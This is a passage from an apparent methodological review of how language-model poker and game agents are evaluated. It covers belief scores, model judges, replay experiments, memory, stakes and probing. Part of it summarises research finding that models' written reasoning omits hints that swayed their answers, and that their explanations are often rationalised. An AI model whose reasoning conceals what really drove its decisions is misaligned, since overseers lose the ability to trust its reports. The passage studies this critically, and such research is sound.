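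Withholding a score is better than reporting one that only looks meaningful, and stating the reason lets readers tell whether the game was unsuitable or the model was unresponsive. But the rule is fairly lenient. A model passes if either its action or its belief changes, so the results still include OLMo's consistency scores in Kuhn poker, even though its actions never varied in that game. The margins for responsive cells are therefore more informative than the overall margins.

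#### What changed at a higher temperature

When the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 0.2, the number of cells with constant actions fell from 16 to 5. The reference was also constant in six of those 16. In Kuhn poker, OLMo ignored its card at every decision at temperature 0 but responded to it in every group of prompts at 0.2.

Temperature can explain much of this. Suppose a model gives betting a probability of 55% with one card and 90% with another. At temperature 0, it always bets with either card, so its action looks as if it doesn't depend on the card. At a temperature T above zero, the model's probabilities become proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the original probability. At T = 0.2, they are proportional to p^5, so the difference between the cards becomes visible, with the model betting 73% of the time with the first card and almost always with the second.

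Some of the change may be noise, however. A model that assigned betting a probability of 55% whatever its card would also start to vary its actions at temperature 0.2. The fall from 16 to 5 shows that constant actions at temperature 0 are partly a result of the temperature setting, but not that the models were using the state well.

The belief results were much more stable. Belief errors ranged from 0.252 to 0.298 at the higher temperature, and consistency from 0.402 to 0.535. Kingston and colleagues chose the second temperature after seeing the first results, but this is not much of a concern because they report that it undermined one of their findings.

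### Objections to the reference

#### Several equilibria

A game can have more than one equilibrium, and a solver finds only one of them. In Kuhn poker, one equilibrium strategy for the first player is to always bet the king and bet the jack one time in three. Another is to never bet either card. With the king, the distance between these two strategies is 1, the largest possible.

The choice of equilibrium affects the posterior too. Suppose the second player holds the queen and the first player checks. Under the first strategy, the first player would have bet a king, so the hidden card must be the jack. Under the second, the jack and king are equally likely. An agent that assigns 50% to the jack would have a belief error of 0.5 if the solver reached the first equilibrium and zero if it reached the second.

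Regret largely avoids this problem, because in a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium strategy is a best response to every equilibrium strategy of the opponent. For beliefs, an evaluator could solve the game several times and report how much the posterior varies. Kingston and colleagues used a single reference and acknowledge this limit. Using only one makes the belief errors they report less certain, but it can't explain why the models assigned probability to cards that the opponent could not hold.

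#### Exploiting a weak opponent

Scoring against the reference also penalises agents for correctly exploiting an opponent, as in the earlier example of an opponent who always bets. The equilibrium posterior is exactly right for only one of the four opponents, the one that plays the CFR+ strategy. The consistency score is similarly limited because it assumes that later play follows the reference policy.

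This objection is important in general but is weaker against the main results. The models had no memory of earlier hands, so they had little chance to learn that an opponent always bets. The belief prompt also told them to assume an opponent who could not be exploited, and the equilibrium posterior is a reasonable answer to that prompt. The objection matters more for the runs with memory, where belief errors rose for all three models. The increase could mean that their beliefs got worse or that they began to learn how the opponent actually played.

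#### Different prompts for beliefs and actions

Only the belief prompt described the opponent, and this difference between the prompts may explain some of the low consistency. This is probably the most serious objection to the consistency results, and only a test with matching prompts can settle it.

It does not affect the belief errors in the same way, since those depend only on the belief prompt. A shorter prompt might produce better beliefs if the length or wording of this one confused the models, but the errors did not come from a lack of instructions.

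#### Small models

All three models have 12 to 14 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers). They are far weaker than the leading models in Game Arena or the GTO Wizard Benchmark, so their results are weak evidence about those models. At temperature 0, the ten repetitions of each cell vary only the deal, so the narrow error margins measure how much the results depend on the cards and don't cover how much they would change with another prompt or model.

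Kingston and colleagues chose small models to test the method before spending more on computation. They are now running a larger study with models of around 30 billion parameters, including reasoning models, in deeper games.

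## Checking explanations against actions and facts

Scores for an agent's actions and stated beliefs don't cover the reasons it gives. Suppose an agent faces a bet of 50 chips into a pot of 100, writes "I need 25% to call and I have about 40%", and calls. An evaluator can ask three separate questions about that explanation, but audits often combine them into one score.

| Question | How to answer it | Is a log enough? |
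|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation factually right? | compare its claims with the cards, pot odds and equity | yes, if the game supplies a reference |
| Does it agree with the action? | compare the action it argues for with the action taken | yes |
| Did it produce the action? | change the reasoning or the situation and see whether the action changes | no |

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the decision. If an agent argues for folding and then calls, the contradiction counts against faithfulness, because the agent is not acting on its stated reasons. But agreement between an explanation and an action doesn't prove faithfulness, because two different agents can leave the same log. One might work out the odds and call because they are good, while another calls every bet on the river and always writes a suitable reason.

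An explanation can also be faithful to the agent's reasoning but factually wrong. Suppose an agent raises because it mistakes the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades for cards of the same suit. If it gives that as its reason, it has correctly explained its decision despite misreading its cards.

### Tests of faithfulness

Most tests of faithfulness come from research on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the main ones. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models changed their answers, but their explanations did not mention the cues. Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning itself, cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

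Young tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding hints that pointed to an answer. The hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, and Young checked whether the reasoning mentioned this influence. The share of cases where it did ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Faithfulness therefore varies a lot between models, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

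A keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, although a short answer may leave out most of the reasoning before it. Many poker studies collect only a sentence or two of explanation with each action, and these explanations may also omit an influence that the longer reasoning mentions.

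Checking whether a model admits a hint is also a narrow test, since the model can mention the hint and still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. The result also depends on the grader. When Young classified the same cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

### Rule-based checks and model judges

A rule-based check is a program that compares an explanation or action with the state of the game. It always gives the same result for the same input, and anyone can inspect its rules, but it can check only the claims its programmers planned for. A model judge is a language model that reads the trace and grades it. It can assess free text, but may misread the cards or favour writing from its own model family.

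Wang and colleagues used both rule-based checks and judges. One version of the rule-based check deducts points for contradictions and missing claims. A stricter version grades only the action, using pot odds, legality, raise size and the ratio of the player's stack to the pot. The judges score each explanation from 1 to 5 on hand strength, attitude to risk, stated goal and use of opponent profiles. For each of these four scores, they must quote up to 12 words from the explanation or write "none", which makes the grades easier to check. They also give an overall score and mark whether the explanation is probably a rationalisation, meaning a justification made up to fit the choice.

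The invented river hand in the TriEx format, in which the agent calls with second pair, shows how the two methods can disagree. The table shows the hand judged first by three simple rules (legality, missing claims and pot odds) and then by the instructions that Wang and colleagues give their judges.

| Point | Rule-based check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | passes | gives no score for this |
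| Missing claims | passes, because every field has an entry | finds a claim to quote for each score |
| Pot odds | passes, because 80% equity exceeds the 25% needed | sees the figure but gives no separate score |
| "Medium" hand | has no rule for this | 2 or lower, if the software counts 80% equity as "strong" |
| "This player bluffs a lot" | has no rule for this | 1, because the agent's own profile puts bluffing at 0.15 |
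| Overall | passes | 2 or lower |

The judge catches a real contradiction that the program misses. But the judge's objection to "medium" is mistaken, because it relies on the 80% equity figure, which doesn't account for the opponent's bet. Neither method shows whether the agent called because it thought the opponent was bluffing.

### Why explanations got worse after the flop

Wang and colleagues audited 2,427 decisions by six models. Both methods flagged far more explanations as rationalised once the shared cards appeared.

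| Stage | Decisions | Flagged by the rule-based check | Flagged by the judges | Average judge score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 1,533 | 15% | 31% | 3.92 |
| Flop | 411 | 27% | 61% | 3.03 |
| Turn | 291 | 33% | 64% | 2.88 |
| River | 192 | 39% | 65% | 2.86 |

All six models scored lower on the flop than before it. The drop ranged from 0.4 points for GPT-4.1 mini to 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex.

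"Rationalised" is too strong a label, because neither method tests whether the stated reasons produced the action. An explanation can get it for leaving out a relevant belief. The results show that errors, contradictions and omissions became more common, but the cause could be the agents, the situations or the auditors.

Decisions do get harder as a hand progresses. Many decisions before the flop are easy folds, for which "weak hand, fold" is a complete explanation. Hands that reach the river usually gave both players some reason to continue. The share of actions that the researchers class as high-risk also rises, from 9% before the flop to 17% on the river, but this rise explains little of the judges' result. The judges flagged 77% of high-risk actions and 38% of the others, so the rise would add only about three percentage points to the share they flagged.

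High-risk actions matter more for the rule-based check. It flagged all 278 of them but only 11% of the other actions, and they account for more than half of its flags. The check probably flags them because the bets are large, not because of the explanations. Among the other actions, the share flagged still rose from roughly 7% before the flop to 27% on the river.

The auditors may also become less accurate as a hand goes on. Their equity figure assumes the opponent holds random cards, which becomes less realistic each time the opponent calls or bets. By the river, an agent that correctly allows for this will often disagree with the auditors' figure.

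We can estimate how large the auditors' error would have to be. Let r be the share of explanations that are really faulty, h the share of faulty ones that a judge flags, and a the share of sound ones that it flags by mistake. The total share flagged is

f = hr + a(1 − r)

Suppose 20% of explanations are faulty at every stage and the judges flag 90% of those. To match the reported rates, the judges would also have to flag 16% of the sound explanations before the flop and 59% on the river. A change in the judges alone seems unlikely to produce such a large increase, so the explanations probably got worse too, but by an unknown amount.

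An evaluator could measure the auditors' error by inserting known mistakes into sound explanations from each stage. To tell whether differences between stages come from the agents or the situations, the evaluator could compare decisions of similar difficulty, such as a hopeless hand facing a large bet before the flop and on the river.

### How reliable the judges were

Wang and colleagues compared each judge's scores with a computed reference. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the judge and the reference ranked the cases in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

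| Judge | Explanations: correlation with the check on actions | Opponent profiles: correlation of scores | Opponent profiles: direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 0.39 | 0.27 | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.38 | 0.12 | 95.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.37 | 0.72 | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 97.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.32 | 0.68 | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.29 | 0.63 | 97.8% |

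The correlations for explanations are low partly because the judge grades the explanation while the check covers only the action, and an agent can honestly explain a bad call. The judges' combined scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the version of the check that tests for contradictions and missing claims. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher figure to combining the judges, but using a different check probably matters too. The judges were also instructed to deduct points for missing claims, so some of the agreement shows only that they followed instructions.

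Agreement with the check on actions was weakest for strong hands, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.22, compared with 0.37 to 0.46 for weak hands. This is a serious weakness because players win and lose many of their largest pots with strong hands.

For opponent profiles, the judges were given an agent's ratings of several opponents and those opponents' actual statistics, and had to decide whether the agent had ranked each opponent too high, too low or about right. Their accuracy was near-perfect, but the task only requires comparing two lists of numbers, which ordinary software can do without error. The results varied much more when the judges scored the overall match from 0 to 1. Grok 3 mini and Qwen3-32B had the highest correlations on explanations and the lowest on profiles, so a judge's reliability on one task is a poor guide to its reliability on another.

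The judges also agreed fairly well with one another, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each approve 90% of explanations at random, they will agree 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 85% would give a kappa of only (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.17. Kappa among the methods Young compared was as low as 0.06 for hints that encouraged a model to agree with the user.

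The judges can agree closely, with a high kappa, and still be wrong. If they all receive the same misleading equity figure and the same rule about hand strength, they will tend to make the same mistake. The six judges were also the six players, so a model could grade its own explanations.

### Scores for poker reasoning

Dai and colleagues used a judge to measure three flaws in models' reasoning: relying on rules of thumb instead of odds and strategy (heuristic reasoning); getting the cards, probabilities or rules wrong (factual misunderstanding); and arguing for one action but taking another (the knowing–doing gap). The judge checks the written argument, while the earlier test checks whether an action is the best response to a stated belief.

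The researchers sampled 20 traces per model. GPT-4.1 mini graded each trace three times for each flaw on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 is best. Each cell gives the average scores for Leduc poker and limit Hold'em, in that order.

| Model | Principled reasoning | Factual accuracy | Agreement with the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.18 / 0.30 | 1.53 / 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 1.68 / 1.70 |
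| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 / 1.03 | 1.23 / 1.52 | 1.78 / 1.85 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.98 / 0.95 | 1.73 / 1.61 | 1.87 / 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 / 1.57 | 1.56 / 1.65 | 1.85 / 1.88 |

Even the smallest model's actions usually agreed with its reasoning, although the facts it stated were mostly wrong. Checking whether actions match reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for checking facts. Small differences between the top scores mean little, because one trace falling from 2 to 0 lowers an average by 0.1. The paper calls o4-mini the strongest model, but in Leduc poker GPT-4.1 mini scored higher on both factual accuracy and agreement. GPT-4.1 mini was also the judge, so its own scores need an independent check.

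In the transcript of the paper's main example of the knowing–doing gap, Qwen2.5-3B argues for a raise and then raises, although the paper describes it as arguing for a fold. The model's reasoning matches its action but gets the cards wrong, calling a ten and a two of different suits "a suited connector, which is a decent hand". GPT-4o does contradict itself in its transcript, concluding that the best decision is to call and then folding, but the paper lists that hand only under the other two flaws.

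The prompt for both hands also contains an error. It states that each player in limit Hold'em receives exactly one private card, but then lists two. An evaluator should correct mistakes like this before blaming a model for misunderstanding the game.

Dai and colleagues tested the judge on 20 professional-style explanations prepared with GPT-5, and it gave them all full marks. A judge that gave every explanation full marks would also pass this test. They had also used good, medium and poor examples to develop the grading instructions, but they revised the instructions until the judge gave the intended scores, so a better test would use new examples with known faults. They also compared GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 as judges on one set of explanations and found similar averages, all between 1.89 and 1.94. Two judges can produce similar averages while disagreeing about individual explanations, especially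 when nearly all the scores are high.

The researchers' own training experiments show how much the score for principled reasoning can depend on style. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 examples of a solver's actions, with explanations written by GPT-5 mini, then had it play against itself for further training. In Leduc poker, its score for principled reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.89, but its factual accuracy barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.88. It also did worse against all seven opponents that both versions faced. The researchers had used the same three scores to select the training examples, so the model learned from writing that already scored well.

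### When a solver supplies the answer

Dai and colleagues next built ToolPoker, which lets a model consult a solver during a hand. The model describes the situation to the solver and receives a recommended action, along with quantities such as equity and the range of hands each player might hold. It then writes its reasoning and chooses an action. Training rewards the model for matching the solver's action, following the required format and using the tool successfully.

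ToolPoker plays Leduc poker well, winning an average of 6.8 chips over 100 games against four programs, while the original Qwen2.5-7B lost 73. ToolPoker's trace scores were also close to perfect, at 1.96 for principled reasoning, 1.95 for factual accuracy and 1.91 for agreement with the action.

But a high trace score does not necessarily show that the model reached the action by its own reasoning, because the solver supplied both the action and the facts used to justify it. Dai and colleagues report that when a version of the system had only intermittent access to the solver, factual accuracy was the first score to fall, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from the tool. When they removed the reward for matching the solver's action, factual accuracy fell to 1.08 and agreement to 1.45, but the score for principled reasoning was still 1.89. The system also went from winning 11.5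 chips against NFSP, a program trained through self-play, to losing 58.5.

A model that consults a solver can describe the situation to it incorrectly. The model's explanation may then match the solver's reply but refer to the wrong hand. An auditor should therefore compare the explanation with the actual game, and the log should record both the query and the reply. To measure the model's own reasoning, the evaluator also needs a run without the solver.

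### Misread cards

Some factual errors are too rare or lose too little to show up in a win rate. For example, Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread suits in about 2% of its hands. If each misreading lost half a big blind on average, the total loss would be 1 bb/100. The model's measured loss was 16 bb/100, with a standard deviation of 3, so nobody could detect the error from the score.

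Scoring an agent's actions may not reveal a factual mistake in its explanation. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.5 held the king of hearts and the jack of spades, called them suited, and raised from the small blind. That raise is normal whether or not the suits match, and the explanation agrees with it, so the mistake shows only when the explanation is compared with the actual cards.

The models may be misreading the "s" for spades as the "s" for suited. Provost and colleagues write the queen of diamonds and nine of spades as "Qd9s", while poker players write "Q9s" for a queen and nine of the same suit. In all five suit errors that the researchers print, the second card is a spade. If the suit of the second card were random, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers selected the examples and also report the opposite error. Replaying the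 hands with cards written out, as in "nine of spades", would be an easy test.

Other errors were more obvious. With three fives among the shared cards, GPT-4 described the board as "five-of-a-kind" and expected a draw.

Software can catch many such errors by comparing the claims with the cards, but the software needs testing too. Singla and colleagues count any card the model mentions as invented if it is not in the player's hand or on the board. In one of their examples, Kimi K2 held the queen and jack of hearts, and the board had three more hearts. The model wrote that it had a queen-high flush and could lose to a higher flush with the ace or king of hearts. Singla and colleagues say that it had only four hearts and had invented the ace and king. Both findings are wrong, because the model had five hearts and was right to consider which cards an opponent might hold.

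The factual accuracy score gives a model zero for pot odds if the model never mentions them. An evaluator should report omissions separately, because leaving out a number is different from getting it wrong.

### Rules for using model judges

- **Leave arithmetic and card facts to software.** Use a judge for claims in free text, and check a sample of both the software's and the judge's decisions by hand.
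- **Prefer categories and rankings to absolute scores.** For example, ask the judge whether an explanation argues for folding, calling or raising, without showing it the action, and let software compare the two. Judges differ in how generously they score, so a 3.6 from one may mean the same as a 3.2 from another.
- **Exclude judges from every contestant's family.** Singla and colleagues use GPT, Gemini and Claude models to judge opponent reading, and exclude only the family of the contestant being graded. Different contestants therefore face different panels, which makes their scores harder to compare. Judges from families with no contestant avoid this problem.
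- **Hide the contestant's identity.** The TriEx judge prompt includes the player's name, which the judge does not need.
- **Report agreement with a fixed check.** Give the results separately for each stage of the hand and each type of action, correct them for chance agreement, and explain what the check measures.
- **Test the judge on known errors.** Include sound explanations as well, and publish how often the judge misses a fault and how often it flags a sound explanation.
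- **Do not use "faithful" for an explanation that only passed a check of the log.** Call it consistent or factually correct, unless an experiment has shown that changing the stated reason changes the action.

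## Changing one thing at a time to find causes

Suppose a log shows that an agent calls 60% of river bets from opponents it describes as frequent bluffers and 30% from everyone else. The descriptions may have caused the extra calls. But frequent bluffers also bet in more situations, so the agent may have faced their bets with different cards and pot odds, and it might have made the same calls without the descriptions. We can't tell from the log alone, because it records only what happened, not what the agent would have done if one thing had been different.

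In a game, an evaluator can test whether the description affected an agent's decision by restoring the saved prompt, changing only the description, and asking for the decision again.

### The replay procedure

1. Choose a decision node and restore the exact prompt, model version and settings.
2. Rerun it unaltered many times, to measure how much the action varies by itself.
3. Change one element.
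4. Rerun the altered version equally often.
5. Compare how often the agent folds, calls and raises in the two sets of reruns.

In this example with invented numbers, the agent faces a river bet, and the evaluator raises the opponent's bluff frequency in the prompt from 0.15 to 0.68.

| Version of the prompt | Folds | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, 100 reruns | 60 | 40 |
| Altered, 100 reruns | 40 | 60 |

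The share of calls rises by 20 percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of reruns in each set, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

which is about 7 points here. The shift is almost three standard errors, so it is probably real.

Counting how often the altered action differs from the original one is a poor measure of the effect, because the agent doesn't always choose the same action even when nothing is altered. Two unaltered reruns of this node would disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. An unaltered and an altered rerun would disagree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Reporting that "the change altered the action in 52% of cases" would therefore overstate the effect, since 48 of those 52 points would be there without the change.

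The evaluator also needs many nodes, since a new description of the opponent will rarely affect a player who holds the best possible hand. A dummy change, such as giving the opponent another name, shows how much of an effect comes from editing the prompt at all. At temperature 0, reruns of the unaltered prompt nearly always agree, so the measured noise is close to zero, even though almost any edit might change a close decision.

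### Beliefs about opponents

Agents in TriEx see their own ratings of each opponent before they act, and those ratings seem to reflect how the opponents play. Wang and colleagues found that the models quickly came to rank the five programmed opponents similarly by aggressiveness, which is easy to see from betting, but disagreed more about risk tolerance.

They also compared the ratings of each trait with statistics such as how often an opponent raised or folded, and reported the statistic that fitted best. Most of those correlations were 0.7 or stronger. But with only five opponents and several statistics to choose from, strong correlations are easy to find by chance. Oddly, DeepSeek-V3.2's ratings of bluff frequency had a perfect negative correlation with how often an opponent's bluffs succeeded.

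To test whether the ratings affect decisions, the researchers changed one trait and left the words of the prompt alone. They used the formula

p′ = σ(logit(p) + δ)

where p is the old rating, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), σ reverses the logit, and δ is 2.5 in either direction. This multiplies or divides the odds by about 12, so a rating of 0.5 becomes 0.92 or 0.08. That is far more than the 0.05 per hand that the software normally allows.

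The researchers ran each condition 50 times on each of the six models. On average across the models, shifting aggressiveness changed the action in 26% of cases, and shifting risk tolerance changed it in 27%. The researchers report that decisions were consistent with the expected direction 89% of the time for aggressiveness and 88% for risk tolerance. They conclude that the profiles have a causal effect on play.

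Wang and colleagues' own noise measurements make this much less certain. Reruns with nothing altered differed from the logged action in about 25% of cases, almost as often as reruns with aggressiveness altered. They acknowledge that the rates are similar, but argue that the intervention's effects follow the direction of the change, whereas random variation has no preferred direction.

That argument is reasonable, since similar change rates can hide a real shift, as in the invented example. But the reported shifts in folding, calling and raising are all below six percentage points, and many go in the same direction whether the trait was increased or decreased. DeepSeek-V3.2 folded 5.0 points less often when the researchers made an opponent look more aggressive, and 4.8 points less often when they made it look less aggressive. Grok 3 mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also changed their folding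 in the same direction both times. If these models were responding to the trait, increasing and decreasing it should have had opposite effects.

The consistency scores may be high because they count unchanged actions as consistent. If so, noise alone would produce roughly the same results. For example, if 26% of actions change and half of those go the expected way by chance, the score is 74% + 13% = 87%. The same calculation gives 92% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with aggressiveness raised and 80% for Llama 4 Maverick with risk tolerance raised, and the reported scores are 92% and 78%.

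Something other than the profile may have changed between the match and the reruns. GPT-4.1 mini's altered and unaltered reruns differed from each other in about 18% of cases, but each differed from the original log in about 23%. It is therefore safer to compare altered reruns with fresh unaltered ones than with the log.

Even a clear effect would show only that the model uses what it reads about an opponent, because the profile is part of the prompt. To show that the model holds a belief of its own, an evaluator would need evidence from inside the model or from decisions it makes without a written profile.

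### Names and payoffs

Some changes should make no difference to a good player. Renaming the actions doesn't change which choice is best, and neither does rescaling every payoff u to au + b, where a > 0. In the first river example, calling is worth 30 chips and folding is worth zero. If every payoff is multiplied by 10 and increased by 5, calling is worth 305 and folding 5, so calling is still better.

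Kingston and colleagues made both changes and replayed 100 hands from each of five random seeds, matching each replayed hand to its original. The table shows the total variation distance between the model's actions before and after the change.

| Change | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| New action names, largest shift in any game except Dark Hex | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| New names for some of the actions in Dark Hex | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
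| Rescaled payoffs, Kuhn poker | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rescaled payoffs, average over the games | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

For comparison, unaltered runs with different seeds differed by 0.02 or less on average, and by at most 0.10 in any game. So most of the shifts are larger than this noise, and some are large enough to matter. If a model's choices depend on what the actions are called, it is not choosing purely by the actions' value.

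Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. OLMo's perfect score for rescaled payoffs in Kuhn poker doesn't show good judgement, because OLMo ignored its card and always chose the same action. A player acting at random would also pass. Mistral's zero in Kuhn poker is more informative, because Mistral's actions usually depended on the state.

Reversing the list of options can show why an agent always takes the same action. An agent that checks every time may prefer the word "check" or the first place in the list, and the log looks the same either way. In Leduc poker, the reversal changed none of Mistral's decisions, so it was following the action's name. Across all the games, the models kept the same action at 71% to 87% of nodes and the same position at 2% to 16%. In Liar's Dice, however, OLMo's choice after the reversal matched neither the old action nor the old position at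 76% of nodes, and Mistral's matched neither at 90%, so the new order seems to have disrupted their decisions.

These results also help interpret tests of belief. If renaming the actions can shift a model's play by 0.2, a shift of 0.1 after an edit to an opponent's profile might be a response to the new wording rather than to what the profile now means.

### Memory

Kingston and colleagues also compared agents that had no memory with agents that had either a running summary or both the summary and a transcript of recent hands. They measured how often an agent took the same action in every hand that offered the same legal options. An agent that uses its memory should do this less often.

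They had 15 combinations of model and game, but in two of them the agent's actions already varied so much that the measure could not fall. Of the 13 that could be tested, nine showed less constant play with memory and one showed slightly more. The other three gave no clear result. Some of the changes were dramatic:

| Model and game | No memory | Summary | Summary and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
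| OLMo, Kuhn poker | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| Mistral, Leduc poker | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Qwen, Goofspiel | 90% | 2% | 32% |
| OLMo, Leduc poker | 74% | 73% | 73% |
| OLMo, Dark Hex | 53% | 79% | 27% |

OLMo's result in Leduc poker is one of the nine, although a drop of one point is too small to matter in practice. The effect also depends on temperature. At 0.2, only four combinations still showed it, partly because the agents' play was less constant to begin with.

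The main weakness is the lack of a control for prompt length, since any long addition to the prompt might make a model at temperature 0 stop giving the same response. Adding that control would help, but a better test would give one group of agents a history in which the opponent always bets and another group a history in which the same opponent rarely bets, then check whether the agents adjust in the profitable direction.

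The more varied play was not better, either. Qwen lost more value than a random player in one of its 20 combinations of game and opponent without memory, in seven with a summary, and in four with both a summary and the transcript. The other two models also showed no steady improvement.

Singla and colleagues tested memory over a longer time scale and with stronger models. Each model in Poker Arena keeps a notebook of up to 16,000 characters, which it can rewrite after every hand. The team ran ten pairs of 20-hand sessions per model to compare starting with the previous session's notes and starting without them.

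| Model | Effect of earlier notes, chips per session | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +114.6 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2 | −109.4 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −42.5 | 0.09 |

None of these effects is statistically significant. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 runs from a loss of about 36 chips to a gain of about 265. If the true effect is as large as the measured one, a test would need around 30 pairs to detect it 80% of the time.

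The paper nevertheless explains the pattern by suggesting that GPT-5.4 makes good use of old information, Kimi K2 relies too much on stale notes, and Claude is unaffected. The claim about Claude is especially hard to justify, because Claude's p-value is the lowest of the three. The evidence that memory affects the models differently is somewhat better. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2 is 224 chips, about 2.5 standard errors if the sessions were independent. But those are the two most extreme of three results, so the gap is only suggestive.

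### Stakes and table conditions

An evaluator can change one condition and deal many new hands to see how an agent's general style adapts to a new situation, which replaying single nodes cannot show. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, with six models at six-player tables of no-limit Hold'em. They measured how often a model voluntarily put chips into the pot before the flop, which they call participation, and how often it raised then, which they call proactiveness.

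In the first experiment, the same model held every seat at a table. Each player had 1,000 chips and the big blind was 10. Over 30 blocks of 100 hands, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered roughly 18% to 23% of hands, while GPT-5.4 entered about 45%. These differences were larger than each model's variation from block to block, so the models seem to have distinct styles, at least with this prompt.

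#### Different opponents

The researchers then seated all six models at one table. Four showed no significant change in style. GPT-5.4, already the loosest, entered pots and raised more often, while Gemini, the most cautious, did both less often. The researchers call this social polarization, but each model's five opponents all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which of them caused it. GPT-5.4 may have raised more because the cautious models kept folding, and Gemini may have folded more because others raised.

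The change also affected who won hands. Six copies of one model must each win about a sixth of the hands, but at the mixed table GPT-5.4 won 31% and Gemini won 8%. A player who enters more pots will win more of them but may also lose more chips in the rest, so the share of hands won does not measure chips won.

#### Higher blinds

In the next test, the big blind rose from 10 to 50, 100 and 200 chips, while every player still started with 1,000. The table gives the average change for each step up, in percentage points.

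| Model | Participation | Proactiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Claude's participation fell by about 14 points from the lowest blinds to the highest. GPT-5.4 mostly cut back on raising, and Gemini hardly changed. Rong and colleagues interpret these as different responses to risk.

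However, the higher blinds changed more than the risk. As the researchers note, the increase also cut each stack from 100 big blinds to 5, and that changes which strategies are good. With 100 big blinds, a player can call cheaply and hope to win a large pot later. With 5, a normal raise commits much of the stack, and the blinds themselves are worth trying to win. A model might play fewer hands because the higher price makes it more cautious, or because it has correctly worked out that some hands have lost their value.

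The evaluator could separate the two explanations by also testing the agent with both the blinds and the stacks multiplied by 20. The bets would look far riskier, but the best strategy would stay the same, so any change in play would be a reaction to the size of the numbers.

#### A shorter stack

Finally, the researchers cut one player's stack to 500 or 100 chips and left the others unchanged, with ten runs per condition. None of the models became reckless when short of chips, and most entered fewer hands, especially MiMo. GPT-5.4 kept entering many hands but raised less with the shortest stack, and Gemini's play again barely changed.

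The study didn't use a solver, so it doesn't show whether these adjustments were improvements. Gemini's steadiness could mean that its cautious strategy suited every condition, or that it ignored its stack size. Comparing each model's starting hands with a solver's at the same stack sizes would help settle this.

### Beliefs inside the model

These tests change what the agent reads or whom it plays. Researchers who can download a model can also examine and change its internal calculations. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which determine what it writes next.

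A linear probe estimates a fact from a model's activations by multiplying each one by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers fit the weights on games where they know the hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, then test the probe on new games. If it predicts the card well, the activations contain information about the card in a simple form.

Steering uses the same weights to change the model's activations while it runs:

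h′ = h + αw

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights that indicates, say, a high card, and α sets how far h is pushed in the direction of w. The prompt stays the same, so if the model then acts as though the opponent has a higher card, that direction affects its decision.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* applies both methods to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three games. The first is a repeated game with two actions, against an opponent who picks between them with fixed probabilities. The second is a larger version of Kuhn poker, with three players, 20 cards and three rounds of betting. The third is The Chameleon, in which all players but one know a secret word, everyone gives a one-word clue, and the group tries to identify the player who doesn't know the word.

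#### What the probes found

The researchers collected 4,000 trials of the two-action game, 2,000 hands of poker and 1,168 rounds of The Chameleon, and kept a fifth of each for testing. They read the activations just before the model chose its action. They also asked the model directly about the same hidden facts.

| Game | Hidden fact | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-action game | the opponent's probabilities | probe |
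| Two-action game | the equilibrium strategies | probe |
| Kuhn poker | an opponent's card | probe |
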